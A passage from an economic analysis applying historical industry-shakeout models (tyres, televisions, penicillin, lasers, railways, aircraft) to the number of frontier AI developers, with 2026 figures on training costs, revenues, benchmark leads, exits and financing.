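| Televisions | 105 in 1949 | 21 | RCA, Zenith and General Electric |
| Penicillin | 30 in 1952 | About 9 by the early 1980s | Mostly the largest and earliest producers |

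Estimates of the peak number of firms vary. In a 1979 thesis, John Dick put the peak for tyre makers at 178, a hundred fewer than Klepper did. James Utterback and Fernando Suarez's count of carmakers stays below 90. But all the counts fall steeply after the peak.

The penicillin industry shows that a shakeout can happen without failing demand. The average price fell from $22,580 per billion units in 1946 to $520 in 1956, and sales kept rising until 1974. Few of the firms that left sold themselves to a competitor, since acquisitions account for only 3 percent of exits after the number of producers peaked.

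The timing of shakeouts has varied widely. The number of television makers peaked about three years after the post-war rush began, while the number of tyre makers took more than two decades to peak. Shakeouts have tended to come sooner in industries where prices fell faster. The price of AI of a given quality has been falling very fast, so if AI follows this pattern, its shakeout should come early.

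Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, looked for signs of a shakeout in data on venture-backed American firms in 155 digital and AI industries. The number of active firms had peaked only in recent years in almost all of these industries, so Beraja and Buera place them early in the cycle. The data are better evidence about AI applications than about frontier developers, because venture capital does not fund Google's or Meta's models.

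### Firms that cannot adopt a new method

Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, attribute shakeouts to an increase in the efficient size of a firm. An invention creates the industry, and small firms enter until entry is no longer profitable. A later refinement lets a firm produce far more at a lower unit cost, but it is hard to adopt, and only some firms succeed. Those firms expand, the price falls, and the firms still using the old method lose money and leave.

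For example, suppose 100 small firms each make 10 units at a cost of $10 per unit, and buyers want 1,000 units at that price. The new method lets a firm make 100 units at $6 each. If every $1 cut in the price adds 200 units of demand, buyers want 1,800 units at $6, which 18 large firms can supply. Unit sales rise by 80 percent, but 82 firms have to leave the market. If new customers had also multiplied demand by six, the market would have had room for all 100 as large firms.

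An earlier version of the paper, *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), traces the tyre shakeout to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916. Car sales do not seem to explain why firms left, and no other major invention in the industry appears to have raised the optimal size of a tyre factory enough to cause another shakeout.

Frontier AI fits the first half of this account well. Training runs keep getting larger, and a lab that cannot pay for one has failed to adopt the new method, even if its engineers know how. Demand has also been growing quickly. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by around 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would multiply revenue fivefold if it held for a year. Revenue must grow by about 37 percent a quarter to keep up with training costs,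 which grow 3.5-fold a year, and Anthropic's growth had already slowed from a quarterly rate of 140 percent earlier in the year. One company's sales are only a rough guide to the whole market.

The second half fits less well. *The Life Cycle of U.S. Tire Industry* objects that Jovanovic and MacDonald allow for only one innovation and one refinement, while many industries have had several. AI developers have already had to move from training on ever more text to training models to reason and then to act as agents. Repeated changes could make the shakeout worse or prevent it. If each change permanently eliminated a tenth of the remaining developers, five changes would reduce eleven to six or seven. If a lab that missed one change could catch up at the next, there might be no shakeout. Followers have usually matched new methods within months, which makes catching up more likely as long as they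 can get enough chips.

Jovanovic and MacDonald also assume that every firm is too small to affect the price. In their model, firms therefore enter in one wave and leave in another, whereas real shakeouts take years. Beraja and Buera rebuild the model with a few large firms that take each other's actions into account. In their extreme case, a small firm sells nothing until it discovers how to produce at scale, so it enters only for the chance of becoming large.

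The Cournot market with room for four large firms can end up with only three. Each large firm there earns 100/(n + 1)² a year before a fixed cost of 4, where *n* is the number of large firms. Suppose a small firm also pays 4 a year, has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming large, and discounts future profits at 5 percent. Becoming the third large firm would bring a profit of 2.25 a year, worth 45 in total, so a year of trying is worth 4.5, slightly more than the 4 it costs. Becoming the fourth would bring no profit, so the remaining small firms give up as soon as the third large firm emerges.

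Three firms survive instead of four, and they keep their profits, because a newcomer would have to lose money for years before it could compete. This supports Dario Amodei's forecast of three or four profitable developers better than the plain Cournot model does, since free entry in that model competes away nearly all the profit. It also allows many small firms to try beforehand, because each one's chance of a breakthrough doesn't depend on how many others are trying, and all of them can stop spending when the last place fills. A market with eleven developers today could therefore shrink to three even if none of them had made a mistake.

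The difference in size between large and small firms determines how sharp the shakeout is. If the large firms have no cost advantage, the number of firms never changes. In one of Beraja and Buera's examples, a twofold difference in unit cost is enough to make that number collapse suddenly. In the median digital or AI industry they studied, a firm near the top of the size range was 40 times as large as one near the bottom, compared with 33 times for carmakers at their peak.

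### Research that pays more for large firms

A shakeout doesn't need a single great invention. In Klepper (1996), in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, it follows from ordinary research, because a firm that sells more gains more from any cut in its unit cost. If a firm sells *q* units and spending *r* on research lowers its unit cost by *l(r)*, the research earns

q × l(r) − r.

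Suppose spending *r* lowers a firm's unit cost by the square root of *r*. A firm that sells *q* units then does best to spend *q*²/4, which lowers its unit cost by *q*/2. A firm that sells 2 units spends 1 and saves 1 per unit, while a firm that sells 10 spends 25 and saves 5 per unit. The larger firm sells five times as much, so it spends 25 times as much and lowers its unit cost five times as far.

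Rapid expansion is expensive, so firms that entered early are usually larger than equally capable firms that entered later. As firms grow, their costs and the market price fall. Newcomers need better and better ideas to make up for being small, and entry stops when even the best newcomer can't do so. The price keeps falling, and the smallest and least inventive firms leave. The survivors should therefore be capable firms that entered early.

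Early entrants were also more likely to become leaders in the tyre and television industries. Klepper counts 105 firms that entered tyre making between 1901 and 1911, of which 11 became leaders, compared with only 5 of the 406 that entered from 1912 to 1925. In televisions, 7 of the 72 entrants from 1946 to 1948 became leaders, but only 1 of the 84 later entrants did. The leaders also produced nearly all of the major innovations in both industries.

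Early entry may explain less of a firm's survival than it appears to, because the firms that entered first were often the best prepared. Among the 265 US radio producers operating when television began, the larger and more experienced ones were more likely to start making televisions, and their size and experience also helped them survive. Google and Alibaba likewise brought computing power, staff and customers to AI.

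Early leaders fared worse in cars and semiconductors. Locomobile gave way to Ford, and RCA and General Electric lost the semiconductor business to companies such as Intel. Many of the new leaders were spinoffs, firms founded by people who had left an existing producer in the same industry. Klepper thinks spinoffs often begin when a firm fails to recognise a good idea and the employees who believe in it leave. Better firms have more of these employees and so produce better spinoffs. Anthropic, a spinoff of OpenAI that now has more revenue than OpenAI, closely fits this part of Klepper's work but not a simple rule that the first entrants win.

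The size advantage applies in AI because a method that makes a model 10 percent cheaper to run saves ten times as much for a developer with ten times the usage. But it depends on each developer having to make its own improvements. A more efficient Nvidia chip benefits both large and small customers, and published methods and distillation spread other savings.

### A design that ends the experiments

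Utterback and Suarez put more weight on the product. In a new industry, nobody knows what customers want, so firms try many designs. Eventually one combination of features becomes standard, which they call the dominant design. Firms then compete to make the standard product cheaply rather than to invent new ones. Those with the wrong design or poor production skills leave, and few newcomers try to enter. On this account, the number of firms should peak at about the time the dominant design appears, and the survivors should be the firms that can produce it efficiently at scale.

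It is hard to say whether AI has a dominant design. Nearly all frontier models use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. If that was the dominant design, it arrived before most of today's developers did, and the industry then gained firms when the theory says it should have lost them. If the design also includes training methods and the tools around the model, developers are still experimenting. The theory is easy to apply after a shakeout, when the winning design is clear, but much less useful for predicting one.

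*Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) tested three theories of shakeouts on cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. One predicts that a dominant design shifts firms' effort from improving the product to improving how they make it. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, production improvements did increase for many years in cars and tyres, starting at or before the shakeout, but in televisions and penicillin they were most frequent at the beginning and then declined. Penicillin's only major product innovation before the late 1950s was a form that patients could swallow, which reached the market in 1955, three years after the number of producers had peaked.

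No theory explained everything Klepper and Simons found. They judged that the evidence best supported a cycle in which successful research makes a firm larger and growth makes further research more worthwhile. The cycle applied to research that improved products as well as research that cut costs. For AI, this gives more reason to watch whether the largest developers are pulling ahead in research than to look for a single decisive invention.

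### Waiting for rivals to quit

Even when everyone knows that there are too many firms, each would prefer that another one left. Economists call this a war of attrition. Suppose two labs each lose *L* a year while both remain, and the market is worth *W* to whichever outlasts the other. If the rival quits with probability *h* in a given year, staying for that year is worth *hW* and costs *L*. A lab is indifferent between staying and leaving when

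h = L/W.

If two labs each lose $5 billion a year competing for a prize worth $100 billion, each has a 5 percent chance of quitting in any given year. The contest lasts ten years on average, and the labs together lose about $100 billion, the full value of the prize. When the rivals are equal, the model does not predict which one will survive. It predicts a slow shakeout in which heavy losses do not indicate that a lab is about to quit.

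Hünermund and colleagues combine this waiting game with Jovanovic and MacDonald's account and apply it to penicillin. At first, firms hurry to enter before their rivals. Once several are efficient, the inefficient ones try to outlast each other. In one numerical example, entry almost stops when three firms are efficient, but an inefficient firm facing many efficient rivals has about a 77 percent chance of staying each year. At that rate, more than a quarter of such firms would still be in business after five years.

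The same example shows how hard it is to predict when a shakeout will happen. In the simulations, breakthroughs arrived at random and nothing else differed between runs. In one run, three firms had become efficient by the eighth year and a severe shakeout followed. In another, firms kept entering for more than 20 years.

If one lab can fund losses for longer than its rival, the rival may quit at once. Suppose lab A can fund ten years of losses and lab B only three, and both know it. Outlasting B would cost A at most $15 billion for a prize of $100 billion, so A will certainly stay. B therefore has no reason to pay for even the first year. Access to capital rather than model quality decides which lab survives. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* similarly argues that the largest technology companies have enough money to absorb short-term losses while they look for profitable products.

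Five of the eleven frontier developers have parents with large incomes from other businesses, so this version predicts that the other six would already be leaving. They have stayed because their limit isn't fixed. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public, and nobody can be sure when investors will stop funding a developer that is still growing.

A rich parent may also have less to gain from winning. Bloomberg Opinion points out that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can profit whichever model a customer uses, because they sell the computing power and control much of the distribution. If winning the model market were worth $100 billion to Google, but conceding it still brought in $60 billion from hosting other developers' models, Google would gain only $40 billion by staying in and winning. Google therefore has less reason than Anthropic to hold out, although it can afford to do so for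 longer.

In a war of attrition, each firm hopes its rivals will fail, but a cloud company that owns a stake in a rival AI developer may prefer to keep it alive. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* interprets the price cuts of mid-2026, when leading developers offered discounts of up to 75 percent, as a bet that the survivors will later earn monopoly profits. That would be a war of attrition. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also trying to win customers before going public, and falling running costs can explain some of the cuts. Anthropic's adjusted profit also suggests that not every developer is taking losses to outlast the others.

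### Industries that kept their firms

Lasers are Klepper's main exception. The number of American laser producers rose for decades because the industry was a collection of smaller markets. A laser for surgery could not replace one for cutting steel, and research on one did little to improve the other. A firm that dominated one market therefore had no great advantage in another, and newcomers could start in a market of their own.

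This protection ended when one kind of laser improved enough to replace several others, which merged the separate markets and made a large research budget more valuable. The number of producers then fell by about half in ten years.

From the start, general-purpose AI models have resembled the later laser industry more than the early one, since the same model can write software and answer medical questions. The laser industry is a better precedent for developers that specialise. A company with the best model for chemistry or law could do well for years and then lose its customers when a general model became good enough at the same work. The many niches in Gahntz's Specialized Frontiers scenario would be vulnerable to this.

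Services may also avoid severe shakeouts. Hünermund and colleagues, citing MacDonald, note that the economies of scale in shakeout models tend to matter less in services, and all their historical examples are manufactured goods. Customers buy AI as a service, but its costs are much more like those of a factory, with a large investment before the first sale. Personal computers and search engines also give little reason to expect AI to avoid a shakeout. Only 20 percent of the firms that had started making personal computers were still doing so in 1999, according to The Open University's *Live fast, die young*, and Google had become the most popular search engine within about a decade of the first ones.

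### A bust that lets the strongest buy the rest

In the models above, firms leave because staying is no longer profitable, but in a financial crash a firm can fail simply because nobody will lend to it. Wheeler's railway comparison is about this kind of failure, in which the survivors are the firms that still have cash to buy the others.

Suppose a developer needs $10 billion to finish a model that would be worth $30 billion. It can borrow the money in good times, but in a crash lenders refuse, and its owners would accept almost any offer. A rival with cash can then pay $5 billion for the company, spend $10 billion finishing the model and gain $15 billion, even if it is no better at building models.

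Fortune (2026) describes three booms and busts in American railway construction between 1869 and 1896. At its height in the early 1870s, construction took nearly 5 percent of the country's output. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that data centres will take 3.63 percent a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with an average of 2.24 percent for railways from 1870 to 1890. Until recently, large technology companies paid for much of the AI boom from their profits, which made it look safer than the railways. Borrowing has since grown, and Persuasion puts the AI companies' new debt for 2026 at $570 billion.

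Bankrupt railways seldom disappeared. The track was still useful, so new owners could take over a line cheaply and run it with less debt. After the panic of 1893, the banker J. P. Morgan reorganised many failed lines into larger systems. A failed AI developer would leave less behind. Its data centres might keep some of their value, but its chips would be outdated within a few years and its best model within months.

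An acquired developer's most valuable asset would be its staff, who could leave. Klepper finds that firms produce more spinoffs after another company acquires them, probably because people who lose influence disagree more with the new management. A wave of acquisitions could therefore create new developers, if investors were willing to fund them so soon after a crash.

Cheap equipment could also help newcomers. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the benefits probably would not spread as widely as they did after earlier infrastructure booms, because the companies that own the AI infrastructure are well placed to keep them. It describes open-weight models as a possible exception, since anyone could continue to build on them after their developers had failed.

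The market fall of November 2026 made these questions more urgent. Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) reports that Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in a week, and that a fund of chipmakers' shares was 42 percent below its summer peak. Krugman's *After the Bubble Bursts* puts the fall in shares of the largest cloud companies, the likely buyers of a struggling developer, at 27 percent from their peak. These companies still have large incomes from other businesses, so they could probably buy a developer when few others could. But a crash that cut the value of Anthropic would also reduce the value of Amazon's and Google's stakes in it, just when they might want to make acquisitions.

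Wheeler wants regulators to act before a bust. Beraja and Buera reach nearly the opposite conclusion for industries where firms enter mainly for the chance to become large. There, a government can wait and subsidise small firms only if the market becomes too concentrated, because the promise of later help is enough to attract entrants now. Firms have to believe the promise, and Beraja and Buera acknowledge that a government might break it if the subsidies became too expensive. The firms in their model also never run out of cash, so the model leaves out the kind of bust that worries Wheeler. Waiting is much riskier if a crash could put most of the industry's researchers and chips in the hands of two or three companies before the government decides whether to step in.

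## What costs, leads and exits in AI show so far

Anthropic made the largest stock-market debut on record in November 2026, while the market was falling. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the public offering raised $81.3 billion and a private sale at the same price raised another $26 billion, for a total of $107.3 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) also puts the total at more than $107 billion. Some of the shares sold belonged to Anthropic's founders, so the company received about $105 billion.

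A developer that can raise this much in a falling market can stay in business for years, even with poor results. The survival of the leading developers so far is therefore weak evidence about how many the market can support. Their costs, revenues and leads are better evidence.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

Estimates of how fast training costs grow vary. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that the cost of a frontier training run had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and expected the largest runs to cost over $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5-fold a year. But Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database and finds that the most expensive known run costs only about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. The cost has therefore roughly doubled each year, whereas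 3.5-fold annual growth would have multiplied it by about 65 over the same period. The database may be missing the most expensive runs, since it has no training estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Total spending on computing power is easier to follow because companies report it to investors. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals cover experiments and serving customers as well as training.

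Frontier training runs cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the computing power used in frontier training runs. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power still goes to other uses, so frontier developers can outbid other users for a while. After that, the cost of competing should grow more slowly unless chips become more expensive. Dario Amodei's forecast of three or four developers is about this later stage, so data from 2026 can't test it.

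The companies that build data centres are also reaching the limit of what they can fund from their operations. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Worldwide, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

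SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, is spending even faster relative to its size. Its capital spending in the third quarter was $19.6 billion, $16.4 billion of it on AI, while its total revenue was $14.6 billion (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). The company expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter (Hargreaves Lansdown, 2026, *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*).

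SpaceX owns the largest known AI data centre, yet its Grok models have been less successful than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Money and chips alone have not been enough to put Grok in the lead. Most of SpaceX's $7.6 billion in quarterly AI revenue comes from renting computing power to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. This is a good business that doesn't depend on having the best models, and it perhaps gives SpaceX less reason to keep paying for its own.

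### Whether revenue is keeping up

In the entry models, the number of developers depends on whether the market grows faster than the cost of competing in it. By that measure, both leading developers have improved, though from very different positions. The table combines figures from Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

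| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | $2.37 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $1.60 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $5.2 billion | $2.04 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.04 |

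The comparison slightly favors Anthropic. Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because the company's rising value increased the value of its convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares. Anthropic's amended filing reports an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent for the third quarter, above the 11 percent in earlier press reports.

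OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 5.5 times as much as a year earlier. If the prize in the Tullock contest grew at that rate while the entry cost grew 3.5-fold, like training costs, the number of labs the contest could support would rise by a factor of √(5.5/3.5), or about 1.25. A contest that could support five labs could then support six. On this evidence, rising costs were not yet forcing developers out. But revenue is only a proxy for the prize, and nearly all the growth beyond 3.5-fold came from Anthropic.

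The most recent figures are less favourable. Sacra's *Anthropic* calculates that the company's revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.72 in the third. Revenue rose by 47 percent, which implies that computing costs rose by about 78 percent. Anthropic attributes this to $5 billion of short-term capacity, which it bought at high prices because demand exceeded its contracted capacity. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) suggests that temporary discounts from SpaceX may also have run out. If so, part of the rise in costs reflects a shortage of chips and could reverse when more data centres open.

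Anthropic's sales growth may be a more lasting problem. Its annualised revenue rose 23 percent, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, while training costs grow by about 37 percent every three months. A few quarters at these rates would reverse the result of the Tullock calculation.

OpenAI has repeatedly underestimated its costs. In early 2025 it expected to use up about $8 billion in cash in 2026. The forecast rose to $17 billion later that year and to $25 billion by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). By December it had reached $45 billion, as CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports. Revenue also beat expectations, but by much less. The forecast for 2026 was $30 billion in February, and the latest one implies about $35 billion.

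Spending that rises with revenue also fits Sutton's model, in which only a few firms remain however fast sales grow. The comparison of cost and revenue growth therefore does not rule out this outcome. It is evidence mainly against the simpler argument that training will soon become too expensive for more than one or two firms.

OpenAI's spending is still far from the settled state that Sutton's model describes. It spent more than twice its revenue on research and development in 2024 and about 1.5 times its revenue in 2025. In the settled industry Amodei describes, training takes a third of revenue.

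### How long leads last

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one scale. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median model stayed in first place for about seven weeks. A developer that replaces its own leading model shortens that median without losing the lead.

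The table gives Epoch AI's scores for models released between February and April 2026. The frontier advances by about 14 points a year, so each gap in points can also be expressed in months.

| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
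| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

The uncertainty ranges of the four American models overlap so much that their order could easily be different. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Two points is about seven weeks of progress. By December, Anthropic had the top score on a separate index that Sebastian Raschka used.

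These short leads are hard to reconcile with a market that has already tipped towards one developer. The economist DeLong's *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* draws a similar conclusion from a chart in which the top model's edge over the rest shrinks from 26 percent to 6 percent. But the index behind the chart has no natural zero, so percentages of a score mean little. Adding 100 points to every model's score would shrink the percentages without changing the models. Gaps in points or months are safer to compare.

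Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed in 2025. On Epoch AI's index, however, the lag of open-weight models grew slightly between October 2025 and the spring of 2026. The lag is also longer in some fields, such as hacking, where tests put the best open-weight model in October 2026 six to seven months behind, compared with an average of four months on the general index.

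Followers have caught up using surprisingly little computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148, about the same as xAI's Grok 4 from six months earlier and slightly below GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot trained it with about a ninetieth of the computing power used for Grok 4 and about a tenth of that used for GPT-5. Epoch AI calls its estimates for both American models speculative, and Moonshot may have benefited from published methods or from other companies' models. Even the tenfold gap is still good evidence that a developer can get close to the frontier without matching the leaders' spending.

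Developers close to the frontier have earned far less than the leaders. China's six best-known developers earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This supports the view that many developers can make good models, but not the view that many can earn enough from them to pay for the next ones.

The leaders' revenues don't follow the index closely either. OpenAI topped the index in September but earned less than Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra was the best model at mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 beat it by three points at software engineering, which is Anthropic's strongest business. This was a contest with more than one prize, which leaves room for more developers than a single overall ranking would.

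Customers respond to new models, sometimes quickly. Khaleej Times cites data from the expenses company Ramp showing that GPT-6 Astra took about 13 percent of business spending on AI and Claude Fable about 8 percent. Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which is better at a task. A seven-week lead can therefore be worth a lot of money, but the next release can end that lead.

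### Whether AI research has widened the margin

Developers now depend heavily on their own models for research. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Epoch AI found that the value of the work coding agents do for OpenAI's researchers, priced at customer rates, had recently doubled about every month. If this work speeds up the leader more than its rivals, the intelligence feedback loop that worries Korinek and Vipra may have begun.

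Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress at the frontier has accelerated, and attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models first became available in September 2024, and several developers soon had them. Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year on the capabilities index, compared with 6 for other models.

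At the faster pace, a two-month lead equals 2.3 points instead of one, though the lead in time is the same. The test of the feedback loop is therefore whether leads now last longer. Up to the summer of 2026 they did not, and the longest lead came before AI could do much research.

The slightly wider gap between open and closed models is the best evidence on the other side, but it could have other causes, including limits on Chinese developers' access to chips and better defences against distillation. It is also a gap between two groups of developers, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI.

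Public rankings also omit models that developers don't release publicly. According to CNAS, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because the model could find so many unknown software flaws. Someone comparing public models that month would have underestimated what Anthropic's own researchers could use.

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Globaia points out that the result is a subjective estimate for a single lab, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic argued that publishing this evidence could speed up other developers. If that is true, at least some of the gains come from methods that rivals could copy, which would make the leader's advantage easier to lose. But without similar assessments of OpenAI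 and Google, outsiders can't tell whether the gap between the three companies is growing.

### Who has entered and who has left

Most developers that have given up on frontier models did so without going bankrupt. The table lists the best-known exits since 2022, along with a merger and some late entrants.

| Developer | Date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | March 2024 | Microsoft hired two co-founders and most of the staff, and licensed the models | Left the frontier |
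| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon hired its leaders and licensed its technology | Left the frontier |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google hired its founders and licensed its models | Stopped training its own large models |
| 01.AI | Early 2025 | Stopped training its largest models | Builds on other developers' models |
| Baichuan | 2025 | Narrowed its work to medicine | Left the general-purpose race |
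| xAI | February 2026 | Merged with SpaceX | Still trains frontier models |
| DeepSeek | Founded 2023 | Entered with money from its founder's hedge fund | Caught up |
| Moonshot AI | Founded 2023 | Entered with private investment | Caught up |
| Meta | 2025 to 2026 | Reorganised its AI work into a new lab | Returned to within about four months of the leader |

xAI is both a late entrant and a merger. It was founded in 2023 and had caught up with the leaders before it joined SpaceX in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). The merger did not reduce the number of developers, because SpaceX had no frontier models of its own. It did give xAI an owner with other sources of income.

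Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all survived as companies, so a count of closures would miss them. In each case, a much larger company hired the people it wanted and licensed the technology without buying the rest of the business. This differs from the penicillin shakeout, in which few firms sold themselves to competitors. These deals also moved researchers to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which already had the most computing power to offer them.

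Falling behind technically doesn't explain every exit. Inflection had announced a model close to GPT-4 less than two weeks before Microsoft hired its leaders. But Inflection had few paying customers, and its next model would have cost much more than the last. This fits the view that competing at the frontier requires a large and growing income, or an owner with one.

The timing fits a shakeout less well. The exits came mainly in 2024 and 2025, among young companies with little revenue, and none of the eleven current frontier developers has stopped training general-purpose models. Small companies often fail in growing industries that never have a shakeout. The late entrants also show that a young company could still reach the frontier after 2022, although one founded in 2026 would have to spend far more.

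### How finance postpones exits

Anthropic raised about $200 billion in 2026, including $30 billion in February, $65 billion in May and the November share sale. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. In November it added $11 billion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). The total of $133 billion is well above the $85 billion in cash that OpenAI expects to use up in 2026 and 2027 combined, so it could remain in business through 2027 whether or not the market can support it.

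Anthropic has more money but has also promised to spend far more. It has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, half of it before 2031. At the end of September it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the share sale raised this to about $237 billion. If Anthropic earned nothing and the payments after the first year were spread evenly up to 2031, this money would cover the payments for almost two and a half years, leaving out salaries and other costs. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from a study of Anthropic's plans that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power.

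Some of the money comes from companies that profit when Anthropic spends it. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other suppliers of chips or computing power bought the $26 billion of privately placed shares (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, 2026). Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of the company. These investors therefore have reasons beyond Anthropic's own profits to keep it in business.

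The eleven developers could therefore still be in business for different reasons. The market may have room for all of them, several may be losing money while they wait for others to quit, or investors may have misjudged how many can succeed. All three explanations predict heavy spending and few exits while money is easy to raise.

A developer that pays for its next model out of its own income would be much better evidence of room in the market. Anthropic comes closest among the developers without a rich parent company. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. OpenAI said in February that it did not expect to generate more cash than it uses until 2030, so its survival until then will depend on investors as well as customers.

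## What state support has done to the number of firms

Customers and investors have paid for nearly everything frontier developers have bought so far, so there is only a short record in AI of how public money affects the number of firms. The record is longer in older industries, where state support increased the number of firms in some cases and helped reduce it in others.

| Industry | What the state did | Number of firms |
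|---|---|---|
| Wide-bodied airliners, from 1970 | European governments gave Airbus loans that it had to repay only out of profits | Probably two instead of one |
| Chinese shipbuilding, 2006 to 2013 | Cheap land, quick licences, cheap steel and loans | 143 new firms instead of 64 |
| South Korean heavy industry, late 1970s | A national drive to promote heavy industry | A few conglomerates came to dominate |
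| US defence, from 1993 | Encouraged contractors to merge as budgets shrank | 51 large contractors became 5 |

### A second maker of wide-bodied aircraft

Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, simulated the rivalry between the Airbus A300 and the Boeing 767 to estimate what would have happened without the Airbus loans. In their model, each company spends $1.5 billion to develop its aircraft, and its direct production cost falls by about 13 percent each time its cumulative output doubles. They adjusted the model until it matched the price, sales and market shares of 1984.

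In Baldwin and Krugman's main simulation, Airbus loses about $1.5 billion (in 1974 dollars), so a private company would not have built the A300. Boeing earns $1 billion with Airbus in the market and $6.3 billion without it. A 767 costs $52 million in 1982 if Boeing has a rival and $70 million if it doesn't. Baldwin and Krugman conclude that the world market never had room for more than two makers of very similar aircraft, and perhaps for only one without state help. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had already built similar three-engined jets, and both lost money on them. Lockheed then stopped making civil aircraft.

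In Spencer and Brander's textbook example, Boeing stays out of the market once Europe commits to a subsidy, but in reality Boeing entered. Europe therefore gained from cheaper aircraft rather than captured profits, and in the main simulation this gain was slightly less than what taxpayers had paid.

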